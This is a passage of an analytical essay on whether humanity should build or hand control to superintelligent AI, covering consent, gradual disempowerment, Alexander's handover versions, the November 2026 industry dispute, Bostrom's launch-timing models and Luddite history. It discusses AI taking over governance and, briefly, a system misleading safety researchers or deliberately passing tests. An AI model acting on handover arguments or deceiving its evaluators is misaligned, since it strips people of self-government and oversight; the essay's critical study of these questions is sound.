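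Neither side can demand that everyone consent, because among eight billion people someone will always object to building superintelligence and someone else to banning it. Doctors need each patient's agreement before they operate, but governments that voters can remove decide about shared risks such as nuclear power stations. They decide under known rules, and the losing side has to accept the decision until the next vote. By this standard, a company that builds superintelligence on its own authority and a saboteur who burns down its data centre are both in the wrong, while a parliament could properly allow or forbid the project.

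No parliament represents everyone whom superintelligence would affect. If the United States Congress approved it, people in Kenya and Indonesia would bear the risk without a vote. A treaty would represent more people, though many of the governments that signed it would not answer to voters. Countries that enforced a ban on a state that refused to sign would face the same objection.

### People who do not exist yet

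Future people cannot consent to decisions made now. The Lifeboat essay counts this against neo-Luddites, but developers also choose for future people. We can't ask which policy a particular future person would prefer, because a ban and a superintelligence would lead to different people being born.

We can try to leave later generations able to choose for themselves. This principle favours waiting, because a later generation can end a pause but nobody can undo an extinction. It also counts against some bans. If governments could stop superintelligence only by building a worldwide surveillance system that nobody could later dismantle, they would be taking a different choice away from their descendants. Waiting has dangers too, since a war or a pandemic might leave our descendants with fewer options than we have.

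A defender of replacement might say that the machines we could create would surely vote to exist. Defenders of humanity can answer that beings that never exist have no claims, but then they can't appeal to the wishes of unborn humans either. They need another argument that humanity should continue, such as Cohen's or Scheffler's.

### Whether unmodified humans would last

The Lifeboat essay's ideal is that everyone chooses for themselves, so that some people become posthuman and others stay as they are. Torres expects those who stay as they are to die out. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Someone who wants only to prevent final extinction could be satisfied with a world with no human beings left.

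The case for Torres's prediction has four steps:

1. Posthumans would think and produce far better than unmodified humans.
2. They would therefore come to control most land, energy and political power.
3. Unmodified humans would then survive only if the posthumans let them.
4. Over thousands of years, the posthumans would at some point stop letting them, or stop paying attention to whether they survived.

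The first three steps are hard to deny if posthumans are as capable as their supporters hope, so the replies mostly concern the fourth.

One reply, from Hanson, is that law could protect us. Working people could seize the property of the retired but don't, because the laws that protect pensioners also protect everyone else. Machines that traded with each other would need property law too, and might leave human owners alone rather than weaken it. But most workers also have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to retire one day, whereas machines won't become human. European settlers respected property among themselves while breaking treaties with the peoples whose land they took. Law protects outsiders when robbing them would endanger the insiders, and very intelligent insiders might find it easy to rob us without endangering each other. Bostrom's observation that tall people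 don't enslave short ones faces the same problem, because tall and short people belong to the same families and need each other's work.

Another reply is that our needs would take few resources to meet. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us our planet, perhaps as the nature preserve that Moravec imagined. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about 170 billion dollars from luxury goods, would be about 77 dollars, and Arnault doesn't give that to every stranger who would like it. Christiano has argued that a machine might spare us if it cared about us even very slightly. He and Yudkowsky can agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the machine would care at all.

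Our successors might also value us. This is easiest to believe of transformed people, since the first of them would have human parents, friends and perhaps children, though these ties would weaken over the generations. Machines would value us only if people managed to build them that way. Successors of either sort would also have to value our staying as we are. The kind aliens in Williams's story cared about human beings but wanted to remove our prejudices.

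Unmodified humans could disappear without anyone harming them. Suppose a tenth of each generation became posthuman and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves. After twenty generations, the unmodified population would be only 12 per cent of its original size. But people who refuse a technology don't always dwindle. The Amish have large families, and although some of their children leave, their population in North America has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today. American institutions have also accommodated them, as in 1972, when the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

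The Amish show that a small community can flourish beside a much more powerful society. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Amish pay taxes to that society, sell it milk and furniture, and belong to the same species. Torres shows that unmodified humans would depend on their successors' goodwill, which is alarming in itself, but not that the goodwill would run out.

### When institutions no longer need people

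People could lose control of their future without any posthumans or any machine seeking power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Songs and ideas spread only if people like them enough to pass them on. People also have influence through voting and shopping, and that influence is stronger because those in power would suffer if people stopped cooperating.

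AI that does these jobs better and more cheaply would remove that need. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars it spends from taxes on people's wages and purchases. If it neglects schools and hospitals, its people earn less and its own income falls. If automated companies instead pay 95 of every 100 dollars, the government can neglect both and lose little income. People may still be able to vote, but officials who could automate the police have less to fear from ignoring their votes.

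Each of these changes would speed up the others. Companies with few human workers would lobby for laws that suit machines, and those laws would make it easier to replace the remaining workers. AI systems that wrote most of the news and entertainment could persuade people that the change was good for them. Nobody would have to intend the result, because a company or government that kept using slower human beings would fall behind one that didn't. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this, since the owners would still be competing.

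Governments that live on oil money rather than taxes provide a partial test of the argument. Many treat their citizens badly, as it predicts. Norway's doesn't, probably because the country was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests people could keep control if they secured it before they stopped being useful, for instance by giving every citizen a share in the automated companies. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. A state that needed nobody would be new, and oil states provide little evidence of how it would behave.

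### Scott Alexander's versions of handover

Some people think it would be better to hand control to AI deliberately than to lose it by accident. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, from October 2026, Scott Alexander distinguishes this view from successionism, which he firmly opposes. A supporter of handover puts human interests first but thinks aligned AIs in control might serve them best. Alexander finds this plausible. He sees the state as a provider of services such as public order and coordination, and if robots would do a legislator's job better, he thinks we should automate it as we would rubbish collection.

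Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is "Kemalist AI", a reference to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. His argument for it is similar to Kulveit's. A would-be tyrant now needs workers and soldiers, who would rebel if the tyrant went too far. Once AI can replace both, a few officials could take power for good. Making the president share command with the speaker of the House and the military chiefs wouldn't help, because they could conspire together. Alexander also doesn't expect anyone to require 51 per cent of voters to approve each military order. He would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy, not to any person. We already depend on soldiers who believe in democracy, he says, so this would only be "more final".

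The finality makes a large difference, though. Suppose 20 human commanders each have an even chance of refusing an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about one in a million. Twenty copies of the same AI would all obey or all refuse, so the chance is one in two. The real gap would be smaller because human commanders influence each other, but any flaw in one copy would still be in every copy. The Turkish example is not very comforting either, since the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and said it was protecting the republic. An AI army would also have to judge what counted as a threat to democracy, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

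In "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a candidate that cannot lie, has no wants of its own, knows when to ask for advice, and agrees with you on policy more than any human candidate does. He asks whether you would vote for one of the politicians instead. If voters could remove the AI at the next election, electing it would be a kind of delegation, and people already delegate power to presidents. But Alexander also imagines that AI has by then made election propaganda extremely persuasive. A victory for the AI candidate would then be poor evidence of what people wanted. Voters would also have to tell the candidate from a machine like Loop, which would campaign in the same way.

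"Parliament of Angels" gives every citizen an AI representative. You would train yours on your political opinions, and it would vote as you would if you were cleverer, better informed and willing to negotiate for thousands of hours. You could overrule it whenever you liked. Alexander offers this as a way to avoid the risk of corrupt elected representatives without requiring voters to find time to study the laws themselves. The right to overrule makes this version the easiest to reconcile with self-government. Still, someone who had left politics to her AI representative for twenty years would have little idea when to use that right, and if two or three companies trained all the representatives, they could influence every vote.

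Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the two strongest versions "Night Watchman" and "God". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state is a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. On the "God" version, Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that once we were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. After that, people could take back control only if the AI agreed.

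### A slower route to superintelligence

People could also give themselves more time to decide. *AI 2040*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, sets out a plan in which the governments of the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can slow superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't hold it off for ever. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that about ten years of slower and more open development would give people time to solve alignment, spread AI's benefits, and avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

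Teslo regards the plan as the most concrete account of handover anyone has written. The plan partly answers the objection from consent, because two governments would decide instead of a few companies, and the public could follow what was happening. But most of humanity lives outside those two countries, and only one of them holds competitive national elections. Ten years would help only if people used them to decide whether to hand over control, as well as how to do it safely.

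### The objection from self-government

Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay in November 2026. She describes a man at a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the view is more common among people in core roles inside them. This is a newcomer's informal estimate, based on talking to people she met, and it combines those who want a handover with those who are only resigned to one.

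Her main objection is that people in such a world would be "comfortably maintained" but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such an arrangement. This conflicts with Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider, which implies that we should care only about the quality of the service. But most adults would refuse to let a guardian run their lives, even one who reliably chose better jobs and spouses than they would, because they want their lives to be their own doing as well as to turn out well.

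Alexander could answer that people might vote for a handover, which would make it an act of self-government. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his future freedom. A permanent handover is harder to justify than that sale, since it would also bind people not yet born. The objection applies fully to the version that Alexander calls "God", partly to an army that nobody can overrule, and not at all to an AI president who has to stand for re-election.

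Voters acting together do remove governments, and dictators eventually die. People under a permanent AI ruler would have neither of these hopes, though a defender of handover can fairly say that ordinary people have little control now. One voter among 150 million almost never changes a result, and many people live under governments they can't vote out at all.

### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had brought the subject to wider attention in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. In his view, people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, but not that it is good. In November, OpenAI published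 a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should, but the article doesn't say how many employees agree. It also mentions an old company slide that came out during a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine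 human oversight.

Mills also quoted rivals of Anthropic who had rejected the idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wants people to have agency over the future. Both made their goal clear, but in these statements neither explained how people would keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves.

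Amodei answered on the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that handing over governance would be "a terrible idea". His argument resembles Teslo's. For thousands of years, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI. This is a direct reply to the case for President Claude, though he didn't mention Alexander.

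He then distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects automation to save many lives, but he would limit AI's freedom to build the next generation of AI, and he might slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. He also thinks people will want to keep doing some things themselves even when machines do them better. He said that other companies sell much the same products and face the same problems, and he accused some of their leaders of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything differently. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Suleyman agreed with him.

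The distinction explains most of the remarks that Mills collected. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, which fits self-driving cars better than parliaments. Mills also reported that Amodei wants humans to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, although he presented this only as a possibility and said that the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

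Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". That is evidence about Brown, and perhaps about opinion in the company, but it doesn't show what Amodei wants. All the executives also had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, and its rivals gained if customers and politicians thought it wanted to put machines in charge.

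A more important weakness of Amodei's distinction is that separate tasks can add up to governing. An AI that designs a cancer drug governs nobody, but AIs that decide which drugs a health service will pay for, audit taxes or draft laws each do part of a government's work. Amodei's principle of legitimacy would forbid ministers to automate so much of this work that they no longer understood the decisions they approved. But people could apply the principle only if they noticed in time how much had been automated.

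### Whether there is an alternative

Ball's alternative to handover is an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". As The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* describes it, he thinks people are entitled to go on running civilisation because they built it. AIs may join what remains a human conversation. To protect human control, he would restrict knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and might nationalise the industry. The Harvard Salient objects that this would create a monopoly that disadvantages everyone else. Alexander's worry about the army also applies, because a trusted few with exclusive control of the strongest AI would be well placed to keep power for themselves.

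Parekh hopes instead for billions of AIs that work for eight billion people, with none of them in charge. This would prevent any single human or machine from ruling, but not gradual disempowerment, which competition alone can cause. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak proposes having trusted AIs monitor the others, so that dangerous ones never get far enough ahead to threaten the world. That would probably work only if AI improved slowly enough for the monitors to keep up, and someone would have to enforce that limit on speed.

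If each of these plans fails or ends in handover, the only alternative that is no worse may be not to build superintelligence at all. Some critics of the AI companies have reached this conclusion. It is persuasive as long as nobody can describe a stable way for people to control machines far more capable than themselves, and the executives who rejected handover in November did not describe one. But refusing has to be possible, and the man Teslo met thought that nobody could stop superintelligence now. That was his only reason for accepting handover, so if he was wrong, he had no reason to accept it. If the AI Futures Project is right that people can only delay superintelligence, they will eventually have to answer Alexander's question about who would command the army.

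## Calculations of what delay costs and saves

Philosophers and economists have modeled whether delaying better AI would do more harm than good, and their answers range from launching superintelligence at once to waiting for centuries. Most of the difference comes from whose lives they count and how much longer they assume people could live.

### Why huge losses from delay still favour safety

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Bostrom assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. The figure is much larger if minds can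 run on computers. A star's energy could power about 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so about 10^29 potential lives would be lost each second.

Despite this apparently overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and we could realistically delay settling them by only years or decades, so whether people ever settle them matters far more than when they start. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. To see roughly why, suppose that people could use the stars at a steady rate for a billion years. Missing the first 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total, which is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.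 On the same assumption, a ten-year delay like the one the AI Futures Project proposes would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

A real delay risks more than unused starlight, because a war or a pandemic might destroy civilisation while people wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the launch risk by more than the background risk for that year. If the background risk were 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay would have to cut the launch risk by about one percentage point, a million times the reduction needed to make up for the unused starlight alone. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

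The phrase "astronomical waste" originally referred to the loss from expanding late, but writers now often use it for the loss if humanity never expands at all, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

Bostrom's argument favours safety but not preserving human beings. He defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Under that definition, it would not count as a catastrophe if machines replaced us and filled the galaxies with good lives.

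### When only existing people count

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers a person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, human extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each existing person. That would be a very large disaster, but he puts it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not take priority over everything else.

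The result changes if technology might keep some of us alive for thousands of years. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give this a probability below 1 per cent, and even a small chance of so much extra life could be worth a great deal. We would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, or if we died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who wants the greatest total of well-being should always choose safety over speed, while someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed.

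*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this second case in detail. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

### A break-even rule

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose that a person can expect to live another E years without superintelligence and L years with it if all goes well, and that the launch has a probability p of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives an average of (1 − p) × L years. This is more than E whenever

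p < 1 − E/L

The table applies the rule to several cases. The first and third come from Bostrom and the others are illustrations.

| Years left without superintelligence (E) | Years left if it goes well (L) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 60 (a young adult) | 80 | 25% |
| 5 (someone very old) | 80 | 94% |

Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73. He gets 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live roughly 1,400 more years (1/0.0007).

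The 97 per cent risk leaves average life expectancy unchanged, but that doesn't mean people should accept it. Bostrom says that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, yet under the rule that gamble, in the second row, breaks even. To allow for this, he uses studies in health economics which suggest that each extra year is worth less to us the more years we already have. In a typical estimate, the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Applied to the rule, that lowers the break-even risk from 50 to 40 per cent for 80 years, and from 97 to 93 per cent for 1,400. But people's answers to questions about ordinary lifespans may tell us little about what they would risk for a life of 1,400 years.

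Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people care 3 per cent less about each year than about the year before it, which is Bostrom's medium discount rate, then in his model a normal remaining life is worth about 18 years at full value, and the very long one only about 33. The break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Bostrom also considers whether life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise back to about 72 per cent.

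The last two rows of the table show that people of different ages have different interests. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor also have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the objection that a person who has lived for 70 years has already had a full life and gains little from more. He thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

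### Jones on growth and extinction

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs this gain against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise well-being and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The best answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. If AI also lengthens lives, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk.

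A simplified example, with a one-time risk instead of Jones's yearly one, shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 points at today's income, and AI would make everyone 16 times richer, which is four doublings. Anna gains 0.69 points from each doubling, however rich she already is. Ben gains 0.5 points from the first doubling, 0.25 from the second, and half the previous gain from each one after that, so a year of his life can never be worth more than 6 points, however high his income.

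| | Value of a year at 16 times the income | Break-even risk if lives stay the same length | Break-even risk if lives also double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7.8 points | 36% | 68% |
| Ben | 5.9 points | 16% | 58% |

Anna and Ben value the first small rise in income equally, but Anna would accept more than twice as much risk as Ben for growth alone. They disagree much less if AI also doubles their lifespans, because a second car adds little to Ben's year, while an extra year of life is worth almost 6 points to him.

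Jones, alone and with Robert Hall, had earlier argued that as people get richer, they should spend a larger share of their income on staying alive, and that it may be best to slow growth for the sake of safety. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea to support faster growth. He suggested that we may now be rich enough to build technologies that could destroy us but not to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could get us through the dangerous period sooner. Economic growth in general might do this, but it is less clear that AI would if AI were itself the main danger.

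### What a year's wait has to achieve

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option most supporters of a pause want, which is to launch later, when it is safer. We can estimate how much safer it would have to be. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If launching today carries a 10 per cent risk, each person alive now has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and benefiting. If we wait a year, only 99.25 per cent of them will still be alive at the launch. To keep their overall chance at 90 per cent, the launch must have a 0.90/0.9925, or 90.7 per cent, chance of success, so the wait must cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. The real requirement is slightly lower, because this calculation ignores the value of the extra year of life before the launch.

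Bostrom calculates the best launch date on the assumption that safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion every year. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. When m₀ is higher, more people die during each year of waiting, so people should accept a higher risk. They should wait for a lower risk if research is faster, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk more.

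Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent a year because someone with that constant chance of dying lives for another 40 years on average. But death rates are low for the young and rise with age, and only about 0.75 per cent of people will die in the next year. His model therefore has more than three times as many deaths at the start of a delay as would occur. The next table compares his results, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with what the same formula gives at 0.75 per cent.

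| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year (Bostrom) | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. If that rate had reached 1 per cent, the 11 years would become a little under nine, which is still much longer than eight months. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest depends a good deal on a death rate he chose for simplicity.

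In both columns, the best delay can be shorter when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model would be zero.

In his more cautious models, it is also best to launch at risks that most people would find shocking. One of them includes impatience, a better quality of life after the launch, and the declining value of extra years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent or more and research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in this model is when there is still about a one in five chance that everyone will die.

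### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's best-known recommendation is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should develop AI capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work.

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year. The five years before the system exists therefore remove 23 per cent of the risk, and the first 16 months afterwards remove 48 per cent of what remains. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and people can control the whole schedule, the best plan is to build the system at once and then pause for 16 months.

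This advice depends on safety research speeding up as much as Bostrom assumes, but his rates are guesses that nobody has measured. A system clever enough to help with the research might also be clever enough to mislead the researchers. Bostrom says the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so it would lose its lead if it paused for 16 months and they didn't.

In another model, people test the system and can launch early if it keeps passing or wait if it keeps failing. Testing raises the average delay in the five-year scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. The tests are crude, because a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The model also leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system deliberately tries to pass.

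### Critics of the timing paper

Some writers who worry about extinction from AI strongly disliked the paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, listed it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and called it highly disappointing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's models, people his age generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young do, but whether they should want one still depends on the risk.

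In the comments on LessWrong's copy of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who wrote about gradual disempowerment, objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want to live in a world they understand, and they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. That is a reasonable answer about families, but no opposing wish balances the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom accepted that this wish belongs in a different analysis, which he had set aside. If Scheffler is right that our own projects depend on people who come after us, the wish should count even in a calculation about existing people.

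Another critic observed that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The break-even rule does imply this, since a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than a certain 40. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 50 per cent risk of extinction, the chance that any of us would be here would be less than one in a thousand.

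Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories influence the decision. He has also written papers from the impersonal view, and he pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery, because a patient risks only his own life and agrees to the operation.

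The models also assume that the worst superintelligence can do is kill us. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Suppose that 1,400 years of servitude would be as bad as 1,400 years of freedom and health would be good. Launching would then beat 40 ordinary years only if the good outcome were at least about 3 percentage points more likely than servitude, whatever the chance of extinction. Under this assumption, launching is never worthwhile for someone who thinks servitude is more likely than the good outcome.

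Other commenters asked why medicine couldn't lengthen our lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer delay, but said that progress so far has been slow. In his paper, he imagines a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten years. He doesn't estimate in the paper how likely such a treatment is, so we can't tell how much it should affect our plans.

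### If a catastrophe leaves successors

So far, a failed launch has meant that everything of value is lost. But machines that wiped us out might go on to live well themselves. Let v be the value of the future they would create, as a share of the best possible future. If the risk of a catastrophe is p, the expected value of launching is (1 − p) + p × v. Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 per cent therefore gains 5 × (1 − v) percentage points:

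- 5 points if the successors' future is worthless (v = 0)
- 2.5 points if it is half as good as the best future (v = 0.5)
- nothing if it is just as good (v = 1)

If v were 25 per cent, Christiano's rough guess for the value of what unaligned AIs would do for themselves, the gain would be 3.75 points. If the successors created so much suffering that v were −1, the gain would be 10 points.

Now suppose, again for illustration, that it takes ten years to cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, that 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and that some other disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation and leaving nothing behind. The first row shows the share of people now alive who would survive to benefit, counting only ordinary deaths and the risk from the launch. The other rows show the expected value of the long-run future.

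| What counts | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 90% | 88% |
| The long-run future, if v = 0 | 90% | 94% |
| The long-run future, if v = 0.5 | 95% | 96.5% |
| The long-run future, if v = 1 | 100% | 99% |

People who care only about those now alive should launch if success would bring 1,400 years of life. If it would bring only 80, they should wait, because the ten years they would live while waiting matter more. The value of v makes no difference to them, since good machines would not bring them back. People who care about the long-run future should wait unless v is above about 0.8. So a belief in good successors can support haste only if even a catastrophe would probably produce very good ones.

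### Pauses outside the model

All these calculations assume that we can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people saw no benefit and refused to pause again when it mattered. It might exempt the armed forces and so move the research into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A government might also build a powerful control system to enforce the pause, or keep extending it until it became a permanent ban. He adds that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good if it led to more money for safety research.

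Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and an international ban would be the most likely to become permanent. But of the three, only an international ban could stop every competitor, so the pause that worries him least may be too short to help.

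The simple rule shows how much the quality of a pause matters. With a launch risk of 10 per cent, a year's wait has to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to benefit existing people. If the pause scattered the best researchers and the risk fell only to 9.9 per cent, existing people would be worse off for having waited. If researchers used the year well and halved the risk to 5 per cent, the reduction would be about seven times what was needed.

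## The historical record of resistance to machines

A pause can only do good if people can make it hold, and many people think history shows that they can't. They usually mention the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. The comparison combines the claim that resisting machines is foolish, because machines make people better off, with the claim that it is futile, because nobody can stop them. Each claim needs its own evidence, since workers can fail to stop a machine that harms them, and voters can stop one that would have done them good.

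### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddite attacks on machines began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. The attackers claimed to follow a leader called Ned Ludd, who did not exist. Their grievances varied from place to place.

In 1812, Nottinghamshire knitters made stockings on hand-operated frames, a type of machine that was already two centuries old. According to a magistrate's letter from that February, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a fifth of the knitters in many places had no work, so some hosiers (the merchants who employed them) cut the knitters' pay and undersold their competitors in London. Men in disguise then broke the frames of the hosiers who paid less, along with wider frames that did the work faster. They seldom stole anything, and when one of them took some cloth from Clifton, they returned it the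 next day.

The knitters claimed a legal right to do this. Their declaration of 1 January 1812, printed in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, cites a charter from Charles II that let them destroy frames making goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Luddites also wanted minimum wages and wanted employers to stop hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship.

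Yorkshire's Luddites objected to the machines themselves. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* describes how employers were replacing croppers, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth, with shearing frames and gig mills. A servant in the village of Linthwaite testified that 30 or more men with blackened faces had broken his master's tools and threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again.

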